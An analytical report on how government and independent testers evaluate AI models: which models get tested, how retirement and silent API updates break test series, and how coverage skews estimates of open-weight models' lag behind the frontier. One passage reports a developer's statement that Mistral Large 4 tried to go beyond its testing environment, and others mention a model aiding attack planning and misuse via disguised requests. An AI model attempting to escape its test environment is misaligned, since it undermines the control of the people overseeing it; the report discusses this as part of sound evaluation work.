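Some, but not all, of the Chinese models closest to Mistral Large 4 in general ability have had more government testing than it has. The index scores in this table are from Artificial Analysis, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

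| Model | General index | Published government test |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | – |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | CAISI, September 2026 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | CAISI and AISI, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 38 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 36 | Earlier version only: CAISI, May 2026; AISI, July 2026 |

Both governments tested the original DeepSeek V4 Pro, and even its newer version scores two points below Large 4. So Large 4's general ability alone cannot explain why it has no published test.

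Mistral Large 4's rank might explain why it wasn't tested. When CAISI published its report in May, DeepSeek V4 was the best Chinese model it had tested. When Mistral released Large 4 in October, at least five Chinese open models already had higher scores on the index. A tester looking only for the leading open-weight model would have passed over Large 4 wherever its developer was based.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro fits neither pattern. It is Chinese, its weights are open and it has the highest score in the table, but neither government appears to have published a test of it. This is probably because CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, so a model released in the autumn had less chance of a public result than one released in July.

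The lack of a result for Mistral Large 4 is weak evidence that testers neglected it. In early November its weights had been public for less than two weeks, and CAISI had needed three weeks for GLM-5.2. But CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so they could have started with Large 4's preview if Mistral had given them suitable access.

Mistral's older models would be a fairer test, because they were available while CAISI was publishing regularly. But they may have been too far behind to interest testers. In August, Mistral began selling access to GLM-5.3, which suggests it had no equally good model of its own.

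Cost was probably not the obstacle. Mistral's examples run Large 4 on eight chips, which would cost about $5,400 a week at the hourly rate of $4 per chip assumed earlier for Kimi K3. That is half the estimate for Kimi K3, a larger model that two governments have tested.

### Should testers spend more time on these developers?

There is a good case for leaving these developers out. New dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most capable models, so two weeks of staff time spent testing them can reveal a risk that nobody has seen before, while the same time spent on a trailing model will more often confirm that it can do what other models could do last year. If the best models fail a test, most weaker ones will probably fail it too.

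A weaker open-weight model may also add little to what attackers already have. Someone who wants a model for hacking can download GLM-5.3 or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which both score higher than Large 4 on the general index. Another model matters only if it is better at something, easier to misuse or cheaper to run.

Large 4 may qualify on the first of these. It scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, the highest score in the Cyber Index table, though it did worst of all seven models on the other two tests. Artificial Analysis expected it to rank among the top three open-weight models on the Cyber Index once its weights were released. It therefore nearly meets AISI's rule for testing open-weight models, which covers those that might lead in hacking.

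Mistral's Large 4 may also be easier to misuse than a stronger closed model. Mistral says Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench's 40 challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral presents this as an advantage for defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. But an attacker could describe a real break-in as an exercise, and no outsider has published a test of how well Large 4 distinguishes the two.

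Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, also said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected and prevented this. An independent tester could check how often the model tries this and how far it gets.

Amazon's results suggest that risk should not be judged by general ability alone. In Amazon's own run, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. That score does not mean the model could replace a virologist in a laboratory. But the Nemesys study found that Nova 2.0 Lite helped people plan a radiological attack. METR's review covered only AI research, so it would have missed this.

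I think the case for more testing is strongest for xAI and Mistral. Recent Grok models are too close to the frontier to dismiss as weak, and Mistral cannot take back downloaded weights. Cohere and IBM need less attention unless a cheap first test finds something unexpected. Running AISI's 70 short cyber tasks would probably cost several hundred dollars in tokens for a model priced like GLM-5.2, and AISI could save the longer, more expensive cyber ranges for models that do well.

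## What happens to a test series when a model is retired or changed?

A tester can lose coverage it already has. When a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can usually no longer run it, so its only scores are the ones testers have already recorded. Those scores are useful until the tester changes its tests, which it has to do periodically because the best models eventually solve nearly all of the old ones.

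Scores on a new set of tasks can't be compared directly with scores on an old one. Suppose a 2024 model solved 40% of an old set, and a 2026 model solves 40% of a harder set. The newer model is presumably better, but the two scores don't show by how much. If the tester runs the 2024 model on the harder set and it solves only 10%, the tester can compare the two models. The tester can do this only with continued access to the 2024 model.

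Keeping some old tests reduces the need for reruns. AISI used only 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks in its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, to keep the results comparable with earlier ones. But old tasks become less informative as models improve. CAISI keeps results from older benchmarks such as Cybench in the statistical fit behind its capability scales, so a model can keep its place on a scale without a rerun.

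### METR's change of suite

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 is the best-documented case of a tester replacing its tests. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, test software it had built, to Inspect, which AISI develops.

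METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old suite. It left some out because they were too far from the frontier to affect the trend, others because they were no longer publicly available, and others because they needed major changes to the scaffold. It did not say how many it left out for each reason, so the number lost to retirement is unknown.

METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 (a March 2023 version of GPT-4) and o1-preview on the new tasks, using the old Vivaria software, just before OpenAI withdrew both models.

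The new suite made progress look faster. The doubling time for the time horizon, measured from 2023 onwards, fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the shift mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Older models did worse on the new suite than on the old one and recent models did better, which makes the trend line steeper.

Missing models could in principle have caused some of this, because METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models. A rough check is to compare the same two models on both suites, using

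doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time, March 2023 version to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
| Doubling time, November 2023 version to GPT-5 | 159 days | 109 days |

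The doubling time between the March 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 21% shorter on the new suite, about the same as the change in METR's full trend. The shift appears even when the models stay the same, so retirement is not needed to explain it.

The calculation also shows why the oldest model was worth saving. If METR had been unable to run any March 2023 version of GPT-4, this comparison would have had to start from the November version, and the doubling time on the new suite would have been 109 days instead of 148. METR's own trend would have changed less because it uses more models, but it has few points from 2023.

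METR could separate the effects of the tasks and the software because some models were still available to run in every combination of the two. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference, with horizons of 116 and 119 minutes respectively. If OpenAI had withdrawn o3 a few months earlier, METR would have had to make this check with fewer models.

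METR's longer trend, which starts in 2019, combines old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new scores for later models. Its doubling time stayed at 196 days. I put less weight on this figure than on the others because the measured horizons of both GPT-4 versions in the table fell by more than a third on the new tasks. GPT-3.5's might have fallen too, in which case the old scores make long-run progress look slower than the new suite would.

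METR says it is working on harder tests, and it will have fewer old models to run on them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 as retired in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4 in June. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December. All four have scores on METR's current suite, and together they cover most of the progress METR measured in 2025. METR will have to connect its next suite to the current one without these models unless it finishes the new tasks in time or gets special access.

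### Changes under the same name

A developer or host can also make a silent update, changing what it serves under the same model name without announcing it. The update may affect the weights, safety filters or default settings, such as the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. A tester that then gets a different score may not know whether the model changed or the test was noisy.

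The best-known early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), found substantial changes in the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months, according to the summary in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). In one of the 2023 study's tests, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. They read eight of the March 2023 answers closely and found that the reasoning was mostly sound and the conclusion correct in seven.

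Repeating a whole benchmark is an expensive way to look for silent updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper one. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs report the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" repeatedly, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the reported probabilities. To compare two periods, they calculated

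S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. The probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore shuffled the samples between the two periods many times to see how often chance alone produced an equally large S.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking it 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark.

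Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each a particular model served by a particular host) every hour for more than four months. These are the results for six of the ten hosts.

| Host | Endpoints | Likely changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
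| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |

Together, these hosts made 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, or 1.15 a year for each endpoint. If changes happen at random, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−1.15t). A tester therefore has about a 4% chance of the model changing during a two-week evaluation, and about a 44% chance of finding that it has changed when they return six months later to run new tests.

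These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because the method detects very small changes, including new chips or software, and cannot distinguish them from changes to the model itself. Many of the 36 may have had no noticeable effect on any test score.

The study also provides little information about the closed models that matter most to METR and CAISI. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities. The endpoints that did included xAI's models and some of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series.

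A later method, B3IT, works without those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how it searches for prompts whose answers can change greatly after even a tiny change in the model, then sends them again later. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints covering 78 models. A tester could run such a check on the day of an evaluation and repeat it before comparing the score with a later one. If the check detected a change, the tester would still need to rerun some real tasks to learn whether it had affected dangerous capabilities.

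In other documented cases, a product changed enough for people to notice. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. ChatGPT agent's behaviour also changed partway through SecureBio's biology tests, which made the scores hard to interpret.

### Rerouted names and missing settings

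Announced changes can cause the same confusion if a tester misses the announcement. METR added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its current series in February 2026. Google shut the model down on 9 March, 11 days after announcing the date, and redirected its API name, "gemini-3-pro-preview", to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who later sent tests to that name would have measured the newer model.

Google similarly began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October. The older model had been out for eight weeks. Redirecting requests is convenient for a business that wants its application to keep working, but a tester is better off with an error message. Google Cloud typically returns an error when a request names a retired model.

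Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash from January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. A score published under such a name is of little use without a date.

Testers can also lose settings they used before. Anthropic's newest API version, from October 2026, rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Google has deprecated the same setting. Testers who have always run models at a fixed temperature will have to use the default for Anthropic's newer models, and they may need an older version of the API to reproduce an old run. Losing the setting probably matters less for tests with many attempts than for those with one, because random differences partly average out.

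### How much notice developers give

The three companies with models in METR's current series have quite different retirement policies.

| Company | Minimum notice | Promise to keep old weights | Access after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised versions, possibly 2 weeks for previews | None in its deprecation policy | Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
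| Anthropic | 60 days | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime | No general right, but it hopes to make old models available again |
| Google | No fixed period | None in its deprecation policy | None in its deprecation policy |

OpenAI says it may retire models faster if safety or compliance requires it. It offers dedicated capacity through its sales team, so the offer seems aimed more at businesses than at researchers, and OpenAI doesn't list a price.

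Anthropic used to give more notice before retiring a model. An undated earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and a launch-day statement of the date until which each model was guaranteed to be available. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, and 61 or 62 days each for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2026.

Amazon Bedrock and part of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so they may keep a model longer than Anthropic does or drop it sooner. A later date could help CAISI, which already reaches Anthropic's models through cloud services.

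Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which models might be shut down. Google promises to announce the exact date in advance but doesn't say how far in advance. Google Cloud blocks new users from a model a month before it retires. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said it had not deprecated them. A new tester could not start work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only testers with earlier use, possibly including METR, might still qualify for access.

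Several users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that the model stopped working before its earliest listed shutdown date, but the cause could have been a temporary fault.

Sixty days' notice of a retirement is enough time for METR to evaluate a model, which takes it only a week or two. But the new tests have to be ready before the model is retired. A tester that finishes its new suite three months after the announcement cannot run it on a Claude model that was retired after two. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, so a suite used for longer than that will outlast many of the models measured on it.

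Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists restrictions on research into past models as one downside of retiring them. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models and those it uses significantly inside the company.

Because Anthropic keeps the weights, a rerun is still possible, but only Anthropic can allow one. It usually shuts retired models down fully, but made an exception for Claude Opus 3, partly because the model was popular. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

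Companies could promise to run one old model for one tester for two weeks whenever that tester replaces its suite. I think this would be more useful to testers than a longer notice period or general public access. It should also be far cheaper than serving many models to everyone all the time, which is what Anthropic's cost argument is about, although staff would have to keep the old serving software working. None of the three companies' policies offers this.

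### Why open-weight scores still drift

Open-weight models largely avoid the problem of retirement. Once a tester has saved a copy of the weights, the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy, and the tester can run it years later with suitable chips and working software. Having the weights is not always enough, though. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, but METR still carried over the model's old score because rerunning it would have required major changes to the scaffold.

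Testers get a less stable copy of a model when they reach it through an outside host. In the six-host table, 34 of the 36 likely changes happened at Fireworks, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius and Chutes, which mainly serve open-weight models. Two hosts can also serve the same model differently on the same day, with different default settings or, as Kapoor and colleagues found, different levels of compression.

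A tester can check whether a changed version of a model still performs like the original, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. CAISI ran a compressed version that stores the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory needed. To check that compression had not significantly harmed the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

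This is a sensible check, but it could miss small losses. CAISI's own GPQA score for GLM-5.2 was 91.4%, give or take 2 points, so a one-point drop would have been hard to detect. Both tests also consist of short questions, and small errors matter more in long tasks. If a model has to get 100 steps right in a row and compression raises its error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% a step, its chance of finishing falls from 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) to 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰), though the same change would be too small to notice on a one-step question.

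CAISI's results were not perfectly stable even when it ran its own copy of a model. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose by three points between the two July reports, with no explanation. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because the rise is much larger than the 0.9-point margin CAISI gave for the first score. The two agencies may have changed the test software, the settings or the way they served the model. To rule out such changes, a tester would need to save its software and settings along with the weights, and publish them when the tests are not secret.

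Testers cannot save the weights of a closed model, which are what they most need to retest it later. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Kimi K2 Thinking have only scores from METR's old suite, but their weights are public, so METR could run them on its current suite at any time. Their absence from that suite is therefore a matter of METR's priorities and staff time. Grok 4 also has only an old-suite score, and METR can replace it only as long as xAI is willing to serve the model.

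## How does uneven coverage change estimates of how far behind a developer is?

Open developers look further behind the frontier than they are if testers miss the best open-weight model, and closer than they are if testers miss the closed model that first reached a given level. Published estimates of the lag for open-weight models in 2026 range from about three months to ten. Uneven coverage explains only part of this range, much of which remains even when everyone tests the same model.

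Lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a later model that matches its score. AISI treats it as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to strengthen their systems before attackers can download something similar. If a tester has missed the best open-weight model, defenders will think they have more time than they do.

### Counting the months

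yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between when a closed model first matched or exceeded its score and when the open model was released. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind at release, because GPT-5.4 had reached its score on Artificial Analysis' general index that much earlier.

CAISI usually names the closed model that performs most similarly and measures the lag from that model's release. The two rules can give very different answers, as these scores from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's general index show.

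| Model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Of these three closed models, GPT-5 scored closest to Kimi K2.6, and it was 8.4 months old when Moonshot released K2.6. (Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored closer, but neither was at the frontier when it came out.) The first closed model to score at least as high as K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which was 5.0 months old. Both figures are defensible estimates of how far behind K2.6 was, because it had passed the August frontier but not reached the November one.

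Epoch AI's own method measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error, it re-estimates the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and treats two models as level if the open one comes out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. The average lag is four months, or six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

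The same index supports even longer estimates. The best open model was 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at 14 points a year, so the gap is worth:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI also compares an 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same index, with the same models, can give a lag of anywhere from four months to more than eight.

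### CAISI's one-parameter model

To estimate how many months behind a developer is on a general scale, evaluators must first combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In CAISI's statistical model, an AI model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability p = σ(θ − δ), so the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. This lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

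On the scale that CAISI publishes, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the ratio is

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

CAISI's rougher rule, that 200 points triple the odds, gives a slightly lower figure, about 12.5. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 14), or about 7%. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would still succeed about 88% of the time, so easy tests can make a large difference in ability look small.

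In CAISI's results, no benchmark on which both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro made mistakes shows a 14-fold difference in the odds of success. The largest difference is about fivefold, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Some of the gap between fivefold and 14-fold comes from averaging, since a benchmark includes tasks that are easy for both models and tasks that are nearly impossible for both. But the one-parameter statistical model also assumes that an AI model is equally far ahead in every subject. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark and trailed badly in hacking, so a single difference of 460 points describes neither subject well. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks.

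The statistical error is small by comparison. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score equals only about two weeks of progress. The margin covers random error in V4 Pro's results, but not the chance that a better Chinese model existed or that a different set of benchmarks would have produced a different estimate.

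### The best tested model is a lower bound

Adding a model to a test series can raise the highest score but cannot lower it. Random error aside, the highest score is therefore a lower bound on what the best existing model would score. Leaving out the best open model makes open models look further behind closed ones than they are, and leaving out the best closed model makes the gap look smaller.

Here is an invented set of models, with invented scores and dates.

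| Invented model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | January | 50 |
| B | Closed | April | 60 |
| C | Closed | July | 70 |
| D | Closed | October | 80 |
| X | Open | August | 50 |
| Y | Open | October | 60 |

In October the best open model, Y, matches B from April, so the true lag is six months. The score gap also gives six months, because Y is 20 points behind D and the closed frontier gains 10 points every three months. The next table shows what a tester would conclude in October if some models were missing.

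| Missing models | Lag from matching scores | Lag from the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Y | 9 months | 9 months |
| B | 3 months | 6 months |
| D | 6 months | 3 months |
| Y and A | 6 months | 9 months |

If a tester misses Y, the best open model, the estimated lag is too long by either method. Missing a closed model can make it too short. Missing D, the newest and best closed model, affects only the estimate based on the score gap. The estimate based on matching scores is too short when the tester misses B, which was the best closed model in April. If a test series leaves out a premium tier, the estimated lag could be too long or too short. In the last row, matching scores gives the right answer only because two omissions cancel, so agreement between two estimates does not prove that either covered the right models.

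Epoch AI's real scores show the same effects. If Epoch AI had not scored Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.1 had been the best open model in its table, the first closed model to score at least as high would have been GPT-5, and the lag on 20 April would have been 8.4 months instead of 5.0. The longer lag depends on GLM-5.1 scoring 0.06 points below GPT-5, a gap far smaller than the error in either score. This sensitivity to small differences is a good argument for Epoch AI's looser definition of a match.

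Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro would have cut the estimated lag by just 0.7 months, from 5.0 to 4.3, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 23 days later. Several closed developers are close together at the frontier, so a tester that misses one will often have a rival's model of about the same date and ability. For example, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 names no Google model. It matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, and if Gemini 3 Pro was as capable as GPT-5.2, the lag would be about three weeks longer.

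Random error adds another bias if a series includes more closed models than open ones. Suppose a tester scores ten closed models and two open ones, all equally capable, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. On average, the best closed score will be about 3 points too high and the best open score about 1 point too high. The open models will then appear to be 2 points behind, or 1.7 months at the pace of Epoch AI's index.

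A general index can also be used to estimate the lag of a developer with no published result from the main dangerous-capability testers. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.11 in Epoch AI's table. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had both passed that level two months earlier. But Meta's lag in hacking could be shorter or longer than its lag in general ability.

### When testers missed a leading model

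AISI's July estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones would have been longer without GLM-5.2. On the short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, which put the lag at four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. If AISI had tested only V4-Pro, it would have concluded in mid-June that open models were nearly seven months behind.

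AISI's headline estimate is that both models are four to seven months behind the frontier, but V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the main cyber range, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier.

AISI's estimate also left out Kimi K3, which had been available through Moonshot's API since 16 July. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in AISI's joint tests with CAISI, so AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months may have been too long for the best model from a Chinese open-weight developer. But Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, which it had promised by 27 July. Until it did, GLM-5.2 remained the relevant model for assessing what attackers could download.

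In June, the forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* calculated lags from Epoch AI's index, which did not yet include a score for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, so the post's latest lag estimate was probably too high. The writer promised to update the estimate once the score was available.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release, and a tester without access to it would have underestimated how far ahead the best closed model was at building working cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

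The effect of missing Mythos Preview was limited because GPT-5.5 came out the same month and AISI saw a similarly large jump in its hacking ability. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by about 5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. A tester that missed Mythos Preview would therefore have underestimated the frontier on ExploitBench but not on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

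CAISI changed which closed models it counted. In May it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview. If CAISI had included Mythos Preview in May, V4 Pro would still have matched GPT-5, but its gap in points to the American frontier might have been larger.

### The published estimates

Two more estimates help separate the possible causes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, a security research group, used 291 tasks to estimate models' time horizons for hacking and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long it took an open model to pass each score threshold after a closed model first did. The lag was roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

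The table gives these and the other main estimates. For GLM-5.2, the lags in months are the gaps between its release date and those of the models CAISI named as its matches.

| Published | Source | Tests | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Average since January 2023 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Lyptus Research | Hacking time horizon | Several | 5.7 |
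| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | Five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| 29 May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| 2026 | Forum analysis | Nine public benchmarks | Several | 4–6 |
| 2026 | Forum analysis | Eight private benchmarks | Several | 8–10 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis' index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | Four subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
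| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| 17 September 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

### Different tests of the same model

The five estimates of GLM-5.2's lag range from 3.4 months to almost seven. Missing open models cannot explain the spread, because all five estimates are for the same model. The two AISI figures are the cleanest comparison, because AISI tested GLM-5.2 against the same closed models on both kinds of task. The lag was nearly three months longer on the cyber ranges than on the short tasks. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it fits the other evidence that Chinese models have more trouble with long attacks.

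Estimating the lag from a single test can even make it disappear, so a developer that publishes only its best result can look level with the frontier. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, when it announced GLM-5.3, according to Axios. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put the lag at zero. But in Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, which requires models to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 was behind both.

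Tests unrelated to hacking can also show a long lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Developers probably have less reason to train for this than for popular programming and mathematics benchmarks, which may be why the lag is longer than on Epoch AI's general index. But the furniture test also requires understanding images, which some open models may be weak at.

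Test settings matter too. For time horizons that double every d months, a difference between a closed model's horizon h₁ and an open model's horizon h₂ is worth:

lag = d × log₂(h₁ ÷ h₂)

Lyptus estimates that hacking horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, which means that open models' horizons are about half as long. But GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. At the same doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag. The token limit could therefore change the estimated lag considerably if extra tokens help one group of models more than the other.

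### Different dates, different starting points

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, while Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. These estimates may be consistent if the two counted back from different dates. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and four months earlier was mid-April. If Epoch AI counted back from its own publication date of 16 October, six to seven months earlier was between mid-March and mid-April. Both estimates would then place GLM-5.3 near the closed frontier of April 2026. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release instead, it was comparing the model with the frontier of early 2026, and the two estimates conflict.

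The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes Epoch AI's result as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That result cannot be the time between their release dates, because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 more than five weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. This makes it more likely that Epoch AI counted back from the autumn.

For an open-weight model, even the release date is debatable. Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and released the weights later. The lag should run to the weight release if it is meant to show when attackers can download a model, and to the announcement or earlier if it is meant to show how quickly Z.ai is catching up.

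CAISI's estimate of Chinese models' lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but this is weak evidence that China was catching up. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on all seven benchmarks outside cyber, where GLM-5.2 led by about seven points. If V4 Pro had still been the best Chinese model in mid-June, GPT-5, the model it matched, would have been ten months old. So a fairly small improvement seems to have cut the estimated lag from ten months to six.

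One reason is that frontier models come out at intervals, so a slightly better score can match a model to the next frontier release, several months later. CAISI also changed its tests. In May it gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine listed benchmarks in that subject, so it probably carried about a fifth of the weight, and V4 Pro did badly on it. By July CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning. The published figures do not show how much of the change came from the new model and how much from the new tests.

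### Whether the gap is growing

AISI and Epoch AI found opposite trends in how far open models lag. AISI found that their lag in hacking narrowed from between six and ten months for models released in most of 2025 to between four and seven months in 2026. Epoch AI found that their lag in general ability grew from three months to four. Both could be right, because open models may have improved faster at hacking than at other things. Also, Epoch AI's first figure is an average over almost three years, while its second covers five months.

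Uneven coverage could explain part of the narrowing in AISI's estimates of how far open models lag. AISI did not name the models in its 2025 sample. If that sample missed the year's best open model, while the 2026 tests included GLM-5.2, then AISI overestimated the 2025 lag, and the lag shrank less than its estimates suggest.

In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months. By late November, Tom's Hardware was suggesting that it could grow to nine months. This forecast was based partly on tighter American chip controls and better protection against developers who train on a rival's outputs.

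The latest index scores are misleading evidence for the forecast, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests between June and November. In June, GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the leading closed model on the index (51 to 60). In November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 (47 to 65). The leading Chinese model scored lower in November, despite being newer, because the tests had changed. The 18-point gap may include real progress by the American companies, but it cannot be compared directly with the 9-point gap.

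### Private tests and missing models

The effect of coverage is hardest to separate from the effect of benchmark choice in the forum analysis, which found lags of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. Open-weight developers may train harder for public benchmarks, as Epoch AI also suspects. If so, private benchmarks would give the more accurate lag.

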